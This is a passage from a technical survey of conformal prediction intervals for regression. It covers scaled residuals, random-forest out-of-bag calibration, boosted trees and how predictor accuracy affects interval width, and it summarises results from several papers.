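Neither scaled residuals nor CQR guarantees 90% coverage for each kind of case, and no useful method can do so without assumptions about the distribution. If the covariates are continuous, a new house almost never has exactly the same covariates as an old one, so the data cannot rule out that prices behave differently at the new house's exact values. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must allow for this, and its intervals therefore have infinite expected length at almost every covariate value.

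In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, namely coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however the covariates define the group. A crude solution is to use ordinary conformal intervals at the stricter level 1 − αδ. These miss at most a share αδ of all cases, so even if every miss falls in one group of size δ, they miss at most a share α of that group.

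With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this means using 99% intervals to guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth of the population. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous covariates, no method with this guarantee can have a meaningfully shorter expected length. If the noise is normal with constant variance, the intervals must be at least 57% longer than ordinary 90% intervals, although ordinary intervals around the true regression function would already cover 90% of every group. The extra length is needed because the guarantee must also hold for distributions where the misses are concentrated in one group.

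The result still allows guarantees for a limited list of groups. If the analyst divides houses into a few types in advance, calibrating each type separately guarantees coverage within each one. For overlapping groups, such as all sets of houses within some distance of a given house, Barber and colleagues compute a residual quantile in every sufficiently large group that contains the new case and use the largest of these quantiles. The intervals are close to the best of this form if the family of groups is simple enough for the sample size. If the family can pick out almost any subset of the cases, the intervals are again as wide as those from the crude solution.

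*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) points to similar impossibility results for inference on the average or median outcome at given covariates.

### What scaling can achieve

Scaling can still give the right conditional coverage when the data have a suitable form. Dewolf and colleagues proved this for outcomes that follow

y = μ(x) + σ(x)ε,

where the noise ε has the same distribution for every x. If the analyst knows μ and σ exactly, the scaled residual is |ε|. Its distribution does not depend on x, so for independent cases from one distribution, one value of q is right for all of them. The noise need not be normal or even symmetric. The argument fails if the shape of the noise changes with x, for instance if some houses have occasional extreme prices and others do not.

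Dewolf and colleagues tested this on simulated normal outcomes whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean. They sorted the cases by noise level into three equal-sized classes and measured the coverage of 90% intervals in each. They then repeated the test with an estimate of σ that was roughly right for noisy cases but far too large for less noisy ones, using it for both the scaling and the sorting.

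| Score and estimate of σ | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual, classes from true σ | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Scaled residual, true σ | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Plain residual, classes from wrong σ | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Scaled residual, wrong σ | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

The even coverage in the third row is misleading because the wrong σ puts the quietest and noisiest cases in the same classes, where overcoverage and undercoverage cancel out. An analyst who checks coverage by estimated noise level could conclude that the plain residual works well everywhere.

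The true noise level is unknown in real data, and it is harder to estimate than the average outcome because a single outcome reveals little about its variance. On six real data sets, Dewolf and colleagues found that scaled residuals and CQR sometimes covered far more than 90% of a noise class and sometimes far less. Calibrating each class separately kept coverage close to 90%, but this needs more data because each class must have enough calibration cases.

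### Comparisons on small data sets

In their 2023 review, Kato and colleagues found no direct comparisons showing how much scaling adds, and they doubted that any one score would suit all problems. Kato, Tax and Loog then ran such a comparison in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (2024). They used between 100 and 1,000 cases, held back a fifth of them for calibration and repeated each experiment 100 times. They combined plain and scaled residuals with neural networks and Gaussian processes, and CQR with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees.

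The table shows average widths of 90% intervals for simulated data with one covariate. The last column uses data from a simulation by Romano and colleagues with random counts and occasional extreme outcomes.

| Method | Constant noise | Varying noise | Skewed noise | Counts with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, plain | 1.03 | 4.07 | 1.46 | 3.43 |
| Neural network, scaled | 1.12 | 3.95 | 2.07 | 4.33 |
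| Gaussian process, plain | 1.04 | 4.10 | 1.51 | 3.13 |
| Gaussian process, scaled | 1.05 | 3.55 | 1.55 | 3.24 |
| CQR | 2.19 | 4.17 | 2.62 | 2.58 |

No score was best in every case. Scaling helped when the noise varied, especially for the Gaussian process, but usually made the intervals somewhat wider elsewhere. CQR was best on the count data with outliers and worst on the data with constant noise, where an interval around the true curve would have a width of 0.99.

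The poor CQR results probably come more from the fitted curves than from the score. Kato and colleagues did not tune their models much, and they used the plain residuals with neural networks and Gaussian processes that fitted this smooth curve almost perfectly. In the formulas as printed, only CQR includes the correction for small calibration sets, which widens its intervals slightly. On real data from a power plant, the choice of predictor mattered more than scaling. With plain residuals, the average width of the 90% intervals was 53.1 for the neural network and 17.8 for the Gaussian process. Scaling changed these widths to 51.4 and 20.1.

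Scaled residuals also occasionally produced extremely wide intervals. With 100 cases, varying noise and a nominal level of 95%, the neural network's scaled intervals had an average width of 110. Leaving out the worst 11% of repetitions reduced the average to 5.1. With so few cases, a small change in the training set can ruin the model of the errors. Kato and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment if resources allow. But the coverage guarantee does not apply if an analyst repeats it only when the intervals look too wide, because the analyst is then choosing among results after seeing them.

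### Several outcomes at once

A model may predict several related outcomes, such as a patient's blood glucose and cholesterol. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, extend the scaled residual to this case by replacing σ(x) with a covariance matrix Σ(x), which describes how large the errors tend to be and how they move together. The score is

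√((y − f(x))ᵀ Σ(x)⁻¹ (y − f(x))),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. With one outcome it is the ordinary scaled residual. The prediction set is an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, whose size and direction vary with the covariates. Braun and colleagues learn Σ(x) by fitting a normal distribution to the training data, and they can do so for an existing predictor. If one outcome becomes known, such as the glucose level, an updated version of the score uses it to narrow the range for the other.

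In tests on eight data sets with 2 to 16 outcomes, the method's estimated conditional coverage differed from the nominal 90% by an average of 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the data set. With one covariance matrix for all cases, the average gap was 2.8 to 12.3 points. A method that estimates the whole distribution of the outcomes did slightly better on two data sets, but its calibration took 8 to 43 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and it failed on both data sets with 16 outcomes.

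Coverage falls further short in some parts of the covariate space than these averages show. In the worst slice that Braun and colleagues could find, their nominal 90% sets covered only 72% to 84% of outcomes, depending on the data set. They warn that this measure is unreliable without large samples.

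## Random forests and boosted trees

To judge how hard a case is to predict, an analyst needs prediction errors on cases that were not used to fit the predictor. Holding cases back leaves less data for fitting, which is a problem when data are scarce. Random forests produce these errors as a by-product of fitting. Each tree is fitted to a random sample of the cases, so the analyst can compute the error for a case using only the trees whose samples left it out.

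### Trees, bagging and out-of-bag residuals

A regression tree uses yes-or-no questions about covariates to sort cases into groups, and predicts the average outcome of a new case's group. At each step, the fitting algorithm picks the question that leaves the smallest sum of squared deviations from the group averages. Suppose four houses of 60, 70, 120 and 140 square metres sold for 150, 170, 310 and 330 thousand dollars. A split between 70 and 120 square metres gives groups that average 160 and 320 and leaves a sum of 400, compared with 15,200 for either of the other two possible splits. The algorithm can then divide each group again until the groups are very small.

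A deep tree fits noise in its data, so its predictions vary a lot from one sample to another. Bagging reduces this variation by averaging many trees, each fitted to a bootstrap sample of n random draws with replacement from the n cases. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, also considers only a random subset of the covariates at each split, often a third of them. This makes the trees differ more, so averaging them reduces the variation further.

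A bootstrap sample leaves out a given case with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 36.8% unless n is very small. The case is then out-of-bag for the tree grown on that sample. Its out-of-bag prediction is the average prediction of all such trees, about 184 in a forest of 500. If these trees predict $300,000 on average for a house that sold for $320,000, the out-of-bag residual is $20,000.

The forest's residuals on its own training data are far too small for building prediction intervals. If the trees grow until every group contains a single house, the 63.2% of trees trained on a given house reproduce its price exactly, so the forest's residual for that house is only 36.8% of the out-of-bag residual. With normal errors, 90% intervals built from these residuals would cover only about 45% of new prices.

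### Calibration without a calibration set

Out-of-bag calibration takes four steps.

1. Fit a forest to all n past cases, recording which cases each tree missed.
2. For each past case, average the predictions of the trees that missed it.
3. Compute the n absolute out-of-bag residuals and sort them.
4. Round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k. The interval for a new case is the prediction of the whole forest plus or minus the k-th smallest residual.

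With 1,000 past sales, an even split leaves 500 for fitting the forest and 500 for calibrating the half-width. Out-of-bag calibration uses all 1,000 for both and fits only one forest. The method also works with scaled residuals, and the out-of-bag residuals can then be used to train the difficulty estimate.

### Why the exact guarantee lapses

The ranking argument requires the scoring rule to treat all n + 1 cases alike. Out-of-bag calibration breaks this condition in two ways. It scores an old case with about 37% of the trees but a new case with all of them. The old cases also help to fit the trees that score one another, while the new case helps to fit none.

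The first difference tends to make the intervals too wide, because a smaller forest usually predicts slightly worse. The effect is tiny in a large forest. If v is the variance among the predictions of single trees for a case, the random error that remains after averaging B trees adds v/B to the squared error. With 500 trees, this term is v/184 for the out-of-bag prediction and v/500 for the full forest, a difference of about 0.0034v. If v is as large as the forest's average squared error, the intervals are about 0.2% too wide. With 20 trees, they would be about 5% too wide.

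Boström, Linusson and colleagues (2017) write in *Accelerating difficulty estimation for conformal regression forests* that earlier work used this argument to defend the method as cautious. They object that nobody had justified it theoretically, and that conformal intervals should not be wider than necessary anyway. Dividing the residuals by the variance among the trees' predictions adds another mismatch. The variance computed from 184 trees is on average about 0.3% smaller than that from 500, which makes the old scores slightly too large.

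Boström and colleagues propose a correction that treats a new case more like an old one. For each new case, the analyst picks one old case at random and uses only the trees trained without it, both to make the prediction and to estimate difficulty. The half-width comes from the scores of the other n − 1 old cases. On 33 data sets, the correction lowered average coverage from 90.3% to 90.0% at the 90% level and reduced the average width from 0.216 to 0.215, with outcomes rescaled from 0 to 1. The prediction is slightly less accurate because only about a third of the trees contribute to it.

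On 33 data sets with outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the correction lowered average coverage from 90.3% to 90.0% at the 90% level and reduced the average interval width from 0.216 to 0.215. It also makes the prediction slightly less accurate, since only about a third of the trees contribute to it.

Boström and colleagues' proof that the correction is exactly valid has a gap. They show that the new score has the same distribution as each old score and conclude that all the scores are exchangeable. But exchangeability also requires the scores to depend on one another in the same way, which fails here because the old cases still help to fit the trees used to score other old cases.

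An artificial example shows that the gap matters. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and a method predicts 1 if the outcomes it was fitted to have an odd sum and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that, for each old case, this method fitted to all the other old cases replaces the trees that were fitted without that case. If the old outcomes have an even sum, every left-out outcome equals its prediction, so all the old residuals are 0. If the sum is odd, all the old residuals are 1. The new residual is also 0 or 1 with equal probability, but it is independent of the old ones. The half-width is 0 in half of all data sets, where the interval misses half the time, and 1 in the rest, where it never misses, so coverage is 75% whatever the nominal level.

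### The jackknife+-after-bootstrap

Kim, Xu and Barber's jackknife+-after-bootstrap is a version of the jackknife+ that uses the trees trained without case i in place of a predictor refitted without that case. Like the jackknife+, it guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α in finite samples.

The guarantee requires a random number of trees. Meehinkong and Ponnoprat (2025), in *coverforest*, explain that with a fixed number B, all B bootstrap samples miss the new case, while fewer than B miss a typical old case. The remedy is to draw B from a binomial distribution with B̃ trials and success probability (1 − 1/(n + 1))ᵐ, where m is the size of each bootstrap sample. This is equivalent to drawing B̃ samples from all n + 1 cases and keeping only those that miss the new one, so the new case is treated the same way as the old ones. When m equals n, the probability is about 36.8%, so an analyst who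 wants about 500 trees sets B̃ to 1,360.

Fitting takes no longer than for an ordinary forest, but prediction does. With 1,000 past sales, the method averages up to 1,000 different sets of trees for each new house, or up to 500,000 averages for 500 houses. Meehinkong and Ponnoprat wrote the Python package coverforest to speed this up, and report that it can train and predict 2 to 9 times as fast as MAPIE, a package that works with many kinds of predictor. In their regression tests, training was faster but prediction times were similar.

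A comparison of interval widths on four data sets, covering house prices, concrete strength, bicycle hire and crime, used 50 repetitions for each. The jackknife+-after-bootstrap consistently gave shorter intervals and lower coverage than CV+ with ten folds. Split conformal intervals varied more between repetitions than those of either method.

### What stability guarantees

The coin-flip method fails because leaving out a single case can reverse its prediction. A forest averages over many samples, so one case usually has little influence on its prediction. In *Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, Wang, Wu and Nettleton used this stability to prove a coverage guarantee for the simple four-step method. They showed that the whole forest and the trees trained without a given case predict nearly the same value with high probability, provided the squared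 outcome is not heavy-tailed.

As with the jackknife, extending the interval by ε at each end limits the loss of coverage to a term of order √ν, where ν bounds the probability that the two predictions differ by more than ε. For continuous outcomes, shortening the interval by ε at each end gives a matching upper bound on coverage.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary sample sizes. For outcomes between −1 and 1 and a forest with unlimited trees, the bound on ν is about 1.72/(nε²), and the loss of coverage is at most 2√ν. If the analyst extends a nominal 90% interval by 0.1 at each end, the guaranteed coverage is about 64% with 10,000 cases and about 82% with 100,000.

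Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be crude for large samples, and their simulation supports this. They fitted 1,000 trees to 3,000 cases whose outcomes followed a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that its mean does not exist. For each training case, the predictions of the whole forest and of the trees fitted without that case differed by at most 0.237 on at least 95% of the test cases. Although the theorem does not apply here, this difference is fairly small compared with the spread of the outcomes, half of which lie outside the range from −1 to 1.

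The coverage of the unextended interval approaches the nominal level as the sample grows. Zhang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Random Forest Prediction Intervals*, assuming that the noise is independent of the covariates and that the forest converges to the true regression function. Wang and colleagues replace both assumptions with light tails, a growing number of trees and an error distribution that does not become too concentrated at any point as the sample grows.

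### Forests against networks and nearest neighbours

Boström and colleagues followed the design of an earlier study that compared forests with neural networks and nearest neighbours on 33 data sets of about 500 to 10,000 cases. That study used ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. The networks, the nearest neighbours and one version of the forest had separate calibration sets with about a quarter of the training cases. The study compared interval widths using Friedman tests, which rank the methods on each data set and check whether the average ranks differ by more than expected by chance.

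With plain residuals, the intervals spanned about 25% of the range of outcomes at the 90% level and 50% at the 99% level. Forests with out-of-bag calibration gave narrower intervals than the other two predictors and than forests of the same kind with a separate calibration set. The forests were generally the most accurate predictors, and nearest neighbours the least.

Scaling narrowed the intervals further. Dividing each case's error by the average out-of-bag error of its nearest neighbours worked best, and this average also had the highest correlation with the actual errors. A linear model of the out-of-bag errors came second. It is fitted to the errors of the same cases it later scales, which could lower coverage, but coverage stayed above the nominal level in these tests.

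The size of the forests' lead depends partly on the settings. Neural networks had 20 hidden units and nearest-neighbour predictors used 25 neighbours on every data set, which favours forests because they tend to do well without tuning. When the comparison used previously published intervals from tuned predictors instead, forests with plain residuals still beat nearest neighbours on five of six data sets, but their results against neural networks varied with the nominal level.

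Boström and colleagues then asked whether the variance among the trees' predictions could replace the neighbours' errors as a divisor. They used 500 trees, out-of-bag calibration throughout and a stabilising constant of 0.01. The table gives average widths over the 33 data sets, with coverage in brackets. A mean rank of 1 would mean that a method gave the narrowest intervals on every data set.

| Divisor of the residual | 90% | 95% | 99% | Mean rank at 90% |
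|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 (90.1%) | 0.290 (95.1%) | 0.445 (99.1%) | 2.79 |
| Neighbours' errors | 0.213 (90.3%) | 0.264 (95.2%) | 0.383 (98.9%) | 1.42 |
| Variance among trees | 0.216 (90.3%) | 0.269 (95.2%) | 0.391 (99.1%) | 1.79 |

Both divisors gave significantly narrower intervals than plain residuals at all three levels, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Calibration took 0.004 seconds on average with the variance and 73 seconds with the neighbours' errors. Fitting the forest and collecting its predictions took about 3.4 seconds.

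The intervals based on plain residuals had 90.1% coverage, which fits the calculation that 500 trees make the intervals only very slightly too wide. Those based on the neighbours' errors fell just short of 99% coverage, probably because Boström and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that gave the narrowest intervals on the same cases they used for calibration. The significance tests also treat the data sets as independent, although 12 of the 33 are variants of three simulations.

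The averages don't show how much the effect of dividing by an estimate of difficulty varies between data sets. On one data set, dividing by the neighbours' errors reduced the width of the 99% intervals from 0.501 to 0.190. On another, the variance among the trees was a poor estimate of difficulty. It had a slightly negative correlation with the actual errors, and dividing by it widened the 99% intervals from 0.807 to 0.943.

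### Out-of-bag intervals against quantile regression forests

A forest can also produce intervals without residuals. Its prediction is a weighted average of the old outcomes. An old case gets more weight the more often it shares a final group with the new case. Nicolai Meinshausen's quantile regression forests treat these weights as probabilities. If a forest gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to sales at $250,000, $300,000 and $400,000, it predicts $295,000 and puts the chance of a price above $300,000 at 20%. A 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95% quantile of this distribution. Its width adapts to the case, but the method doesn't calibrate its coverage.

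Zhang and colleagues compared these intervals with plain out-of-bag intervals and with split conformal intervals from an even split of the data. They used 60 real data sets with 96 to 45,730 cases and 3 to 100 covariates. Each forest had 2,000 trees, and the nominal level was 90%. They repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 100 coverage estimates per data set and method.

Out-of-bag and split conformal intervals both covered about 90% of outcomes on average, while the coverage of quantile regression forests was often well above or below that. The out-of-bag intervals were narrower than the split conformal ones on almost all of the 60 data sets. They were also narrower than the quantile regression forest intervals or about the same width, except on a few data sets where the latter covered far fewer than 90% of outcomes.

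These results are good evidence against holding out half the data for calibration, but a smaller calibration set would have put the split method at less of a disadvantage. The comparison with quantile regression forests also sets calibrated intervals against uncalibrated ones. Romano and colleagues found that calibrating quantile forests shortened their intervals considerably, so we can learn little from these results about conformalised quantile regression.

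Zhang and colleagues also simulated data to measure coverage at particular covariate values. In one design, the average outcome has a sharp peak, where the noise variance is highest, at more than twice its average. Even if the predictions were perfect, a constant-width interval with 90% marginal coverage would cover only about 70% of outcomes at the peak. The forest's predictions there are also too low because they average in lower outcomes from nearby cases. All three methods undercovered at the peak, but quantile regression forests undercovered least because their intervals widen with the noise.

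Zhang and colleagues used concrete strength data to test how intervals change with the number of covariates considered at each split and the minimum group size. Out-of-bag intervals were the narrowest of the three methods at every setting, and their coverage stayed close to 90%. The coverage and width of quantile regression forest intervals changed noticeably with the settings.

### Boosted trees

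Boosting also combines many trees, but fits them one after another. Each new tree learns to predict the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and the algorithm adds a fraction of its prediction to the total. Some versions fit each tree to a random subsample, which leaves out some cases. But a tree fitted without a case still depends on it through the errors of earlier trees that were fitted with it. The trees fitted without a case therefore do not form a predictor independent of it, so boosted trees generally need a calibration set or the repeated fits of CV+.

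In *Distribution-Free Inference for LightGBM and GLM with Tweedie Loss*, Manna, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an even split to build intervals for car insurance claims. Most policies have no claim in a given period, and the sizes of the claims that do occur are highly skewed. The Tweedie distribution describes such data as the sum of a random number of claims, each of random size. Its variance is φμᵖ, where μ is the mean, φ is a constant and p lies between 1 and 2.

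Manna and colleagues compared two types of model based on this distribution. One was a generalised linear model, in which the logarithm of the mean is a weighted sum of the covariates. The other was LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. They also took several scores from the theory of generalised linear models, the simplest of which is the absolute Pearson residual,

|y − f(x)| / f(x)^(p/2).

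This score divides the residual by a scale computed from the prediction, so it needs no second model. The constant φ cancels out and can be omitted. With p = 1.5, a policy with 16 times the predicted cost of another gets an interval 8 times as wide. A locally weighted version also divides by an estimate of the typical residual size at the given covariates, which can correct the Tweedie formula where its variance is wrong.

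In Manna and colleagues' simulations based on insurance claims, LightGBM with locally weighted Pearson residuals gave the smallest average width of all the methods while keeping the nominal coverage. Scaling the residuals lets the interval width follow the risk. Manna and colleagues suggest that it also makes the residuals more likely to be exchangeable, because it allows for unequal variance, but plain residuals from a split are already exchangeable if the cases are, however much the variance differs between policies.

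The many zeros also limit what an insurer can learn from these intervals. Suppose 95% of policies have no claim and the other 5% all have larger scores. The half-width of a 90% interval then depends only on policies without a claim. The interval includes zero for most policies and has the right marginal coverage, but it may miss every claim. To learn about the size of claims, the insurer needs a nominal level above 95% or a separate model for policies with a claim.

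## How a predictor's accuracy sets the width of its intervals

More accurate predictors have smaller residuals, so they should give narrower conformal intervals. Lei and colleagues worked out how much narrower by comparing conformal intervals with two ideal intervals that require knowledge no analyst has in practice.

### Two ideal intervals

Both ideals assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that y = μ(x) + ε, where μ is the true regression function. They also assume that the noise ε has the same distribution for every x, with a density that is symmetric around zero and never rises with distance from zero. The noise can be normal or heavy-tailed.

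An analyst who knew μ and the noise distribution would use the interval μ(x) ± q, where q is the 1 − α quantile of |ε|. Lei and colleagues call this the super oracle. It has coverage 1 − α at every x, and no other method with the same marginal coverage has a shorter average length.

The ordinary oracle has only a fitted predictor f and the distribution of its absolute errors on new cases. Its interval is f(x) ± q_f, where q_f is the 1 − α quantile of |y − f(x)| over training sets and new cases. This interval has the right marginal coverage, but it can contain y too rarely at values of x where f is badly wrong.

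Lei and colleagues proved that the two half-widths differ by at most

|q_f − q| ≤ (M/2r) × E[(f(X) − μ(X))²].

The last factor is the mean squared estimation error. M is the steepest slope of the density of |ε|, and r is a lower bound on that density near q. The error is squared because the noise is symmetric. If f(x) is slightly too high, the interval loses some outcomes at its lower end but gains almost as many at its upper end.

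Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the estimation error is independent of it and normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The prediction error then has variance 1 + τ², and the half-width of the oracle's 90% interval is 1.645 × √(1 + τ²).

| τ | Mean squared prediction error | 90% half-width | Excess over the super oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.645 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.65 | 0.5% |
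| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.70 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.33 | 41% |
| 2 | 5 | 3.68 | 124% |

At τ = 0.1, the theorem limits the gap to about 0.012, and the true gap is 0.008. The theorem requires a small estimation error and in this example stops applying when τ reaches about 0.4, but the exact formula holds for every τ. Improving the predictor has diminishing returns. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.5 shortens the half-width by 0.49, while reducing τ from 0.5 to 0 shortens it by only another 0.19.

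### Stability and consistency

Conformal intervals come close to the oracle's width if the fitting method is stable. Lei and colleagues call a method stable if, in large samples, the fitted predictor almost always stays within a small distance η of some fixed function at every x. This function can differ from μ. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship usually approaches the best available line as the sample grows, and the conformal width then approaches the width that suits that line's errors.

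The width of the split interval differs from the oracle's by an amount of order η + ρ + 1/√n, where ρ is the probability that the predictor strays further than η. The last term comes from estimating a quantile from a limited number of calibration cases. With normal errors of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 calibration cases, the 90% half-width varies around 1.645 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. For full conformal prediction, this result also requires that adding the new case with any plausible trial outcome barely changes the fit.

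If the predictor is consistent, meaning that its estimation error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, conformal intervals approach the super oracle's interval in both position and width. Their conditional coverage therefore approaches the nominal level for almost all covariate values. The impossibility results on conditional coverage do not rule this out, because they concern methods that must work for every distribution.

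Lei and colleagues apply these results to the lasso when only s of d covariates matter. If the data are bounded and the covariates are not too strongly correlated, the prediction error is at most of order s√(log d / n). Increasing d from 100 to 10,000 therefore raises the bound by only 41%, while doubling s doubles it.

### Five regression methods compared

To see how far width follows accuracy in practice, Lei and colleagues built split conformal 90% intervals around five kinds of predictor:

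- forward stepwise regression, which adds covariates to a linear model one at a time
- the lasso
- the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties
- sparse additive models, which add up a curve for each of a few covariates
- random forests.

They used the same three kinds of data as in their comparison with classical intervals: linear with normal noise (A), a sum of curves with heavy-tailed noise (B), and linear with correlated covariates and uneven, heavy-tailed noise (C). Each data set had 200 cases, and five covariates (in B, their curves) had coefficients of ±8. The low-dimensional version had 20 covariates and the high-dimensional one had 2,000. (The 2,000 comes from the preprint's figure captions. Its text gives 200, which appears to be a misprint.) A fourth setting, D, was like the high-dimensional version of A but with 100 relevant covariates.

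Lei and colleagues varied the tuning parameter of every method except random forests, whose errors hardly depended on tuning. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions and plotted coverage, interval length and test error against relative optimism, which is the difference between test and training error divided by the test error.

Coverage was almost exactly 90% throughout, including in settings C and D, where every method predicted badly. Interval length closely followed test error. The lasso, the elastic net and stepwise regression had the lowest test errors in the low-dimensional version of A, and sparse additive models had the lowest in B. In high dimensions, the penalised linear methods did best in A, and sparse additive models did best in B and, by a small margin, in C.

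Lei and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, so the link between interval length and test error is a judgement from their plots. The link can also fail when noise is heavy-tailed, because a few extreme outcomes can dominate the average squared error but not a 90% quantile. In their ridge regression experiment, the average squared error in setting B was 11.1 for the split version and 6.4 for the full version, yet the split intervals were slightly shorter.

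### When lower squared error means wider intervals

Even without heavy-tailed noise, the predictor with the lower squared error can have the wider intervals. Suppose predictor A is off by 0.5 in 95% of cases and by 10 in the other 5%, while predictor B is always off by 2, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With a large calibration set, they compare as follows:

| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
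|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 5.24 | 4 |
| Width of 90% interval | 1 | 4 |
| Width of 99% interval | 20 | 4 |

B has the lower squared error because A's rare large errors contribute 5 of A's 5.24. Intervals at the 90% level can leave out these cases, so their width depends only on the common small errors, but intervals at the 99% level have to include most of them. Predictor A therefore gives narrower intervals than B at nominal levels below 95% and wider ones above it.

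Small calibration sets make the width of A's intervals less dependable. About 3% of calibration sets with 99 cases contain ten or more of A's large errors, and in those sets the 90% half-width is 10 instead of 0.5.

In the normal example above, predictors rank in the same order by squared error as by interval width at every coverage level, because changing τ scales the whole error distribution by one factor. The two rankings can differ when the predictors' error distributions have different shapes.

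### Training for narrow intervals

An analyst who wants narrow intervals can train the predictor to produce them. Le Bars and Humbert (2025), in *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression*, point out that the calibration step already finds the shortest interval of constant width for a given predictor, apart from sampling error. The narrowest such intervals therefore come from the predictor whose absolute errors have the smallest 1 − α quantile. Their method, EffOrt, fits the predictor by minimising this quantile on the training set and then calibrates as usual, so the coverage guarantee is unchanged.

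The quantile is not a smooth function of the predictor's parameters, so Le Bars and Humbert replace it with a smooth approximation and use gradient descent. Each update depends only on cases whose absolute error is close to the current quantile, not on cases the predictor already gets nearly right or cases so far off that the interval will miss them anyway.

Least squares is the right choice if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, does not depend on the covariates, and the predictor class contains the true regression function. Le Bars and Humbert compared the methods on linear data with four kinds of noise, using 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration cases and 50 repetitions. Under normal noise, EffOrt, least squares and a robust regression that limits the influence of outliers gave intervals of about the same length. Under the other three, EffOrt's intervals were shorter than those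 from least squares.

A calculation for two of these distributions shows where the gain comes from. In one experiment the noise followed a Pareto distribution, which has its highest density at its minimum value, 1, and a long upper tail. In another, 5% of the noise values came from a normal distribution around −20 instead. The table gives the length of a 90% interval for fits that recover the linear part exactly and differ only in where they centre the noise.

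| Centre of the interval | Pareto noise | Pareto noise with 5% near −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, the target of least squares | 2.32 | 6.92 |
| Median | 3.50 | 5.96 |
| Best centre for a 90% interval | 2.16 | 3.36 |

The best interval starts at 1, because almost no outcomes fall below that. An interval centred on the median must reach just as high to cover 90% of outcomes, so by symmetry it also extends far below 1. Robust regression moves the centre from the mean towards the median, which explains why it gave longer intervals than EffOrt under Pareto noise. In the last column, the outliers pull the mean down to 0.9, and the interval centred there is twice as long as necessary even though it excludes the outliers.

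Le Bars and Humbert also bound how much longer EffOrt's intervals can be than the best ones available in the predictor class. One part of the bound shrinks as the calibration set grows. The other shrinks with the training set but grows with the complexity of the class, because a large class is more likely to contain a predictor that does well on the training cases by luck. For a finite class of N predictors and n training cases, this part depends on

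√(log(2N/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the probability that the estimates of coverage on the training set are off by more than this amount. With 1,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the value is 0.064 for 100 predictors and 0.094 for a million. A richer class can contain a predictor with narrower intervals, but the analyst needs more data to find it. Le Bars and Humbert conclude that training deserves more of the data than calibration.

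The bound applies to the predictor that exactly minimises the quantile, which gradient descent on a smoothed version may not find. The method also trains the predictor for a single nominal level. In the example with predictors A and B, training for 90% intervals would select A, and an analyst who later wanted 99% intervals would have to repeat the training for that level.

An extension called Ad-EffOrt lets the width vary by fitting a quantile regression to the absolute errors. In simulations, its intervals were on average as short as or shorter than those from scaled residuals and conformalised quantile regression, and their lengths varied less between repetitions. However, the true relationship was a straight line, and conformalised quantile regression estimated it with a random forest, while the other two methods fitted a line.

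### Predictors with a constant bias

Some errors, such as a constant bias, widen the intervals only because the score measures each residual's distance from zero. If predictor B above were always 2 too low, absolute residuals would give an interval of width 4, even though adding 2 to every prediction would make it perfect. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1 and a bias of 3, the 90% half-width is 4.28, and removing the bias reduces it to 1.645.

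Such a bias is likely when the training data come from a different population than the test data. In *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) trained a random forest on face photographs of people aged 18 to 50, then calibrated and tested it on people over 50. Because a forest averages training outcomes, its age estimates are too low for everyone in the older group. Coverage is unaffected because the calibration and test data come from the same population.

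The remedy is to score each residual, including that of the new case with its trial outcome, by its distance from the average of the other residuals. The table gives average widths of 90% intervals.

| Score | Ages 18–50, 10 calibration cases | Ages 18–50, 50 cases | Over 50, 10 cases | Over 50, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 3.39 | 3.14 | 7.86 | 7.72 |
| Distance from average residual | 3.63 | 3.15 | 2.92 | 2.46 |
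| Adaptive centre | 3.50 | 3.14 | 2.90 | 2.46 |

Recentring removes about two thirds of the width for the older group, but it slightly widens the intervals when there is no bias and the calibration set is small, because the average of ten residuals is uncertain. The adaptive score in the last row therefore moves the centre only part of the way from zero to the average residual r̄. It multiplies r̄ by 1 − s²/(nr̄²), or by zero if this factor is negative, where s² is the variance of the n residuals. With ten residuals and a variance of 1, it makes no correction when the average is 0.3 and 99% of the full correction when the average is 3.

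Conformalised quantile regression did not solve the problem, because its quantile curves came from the same unsuitable training data. With 50 calibration cases, its intervals for the older group averaged 7.24 in width. Recentring corrects only a bias that all cases share. If the predictor is too high for some cases and too low for others, the average residual can be zero, and recentring then leaves the intervals wide.

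### Outcomes between fixed limits

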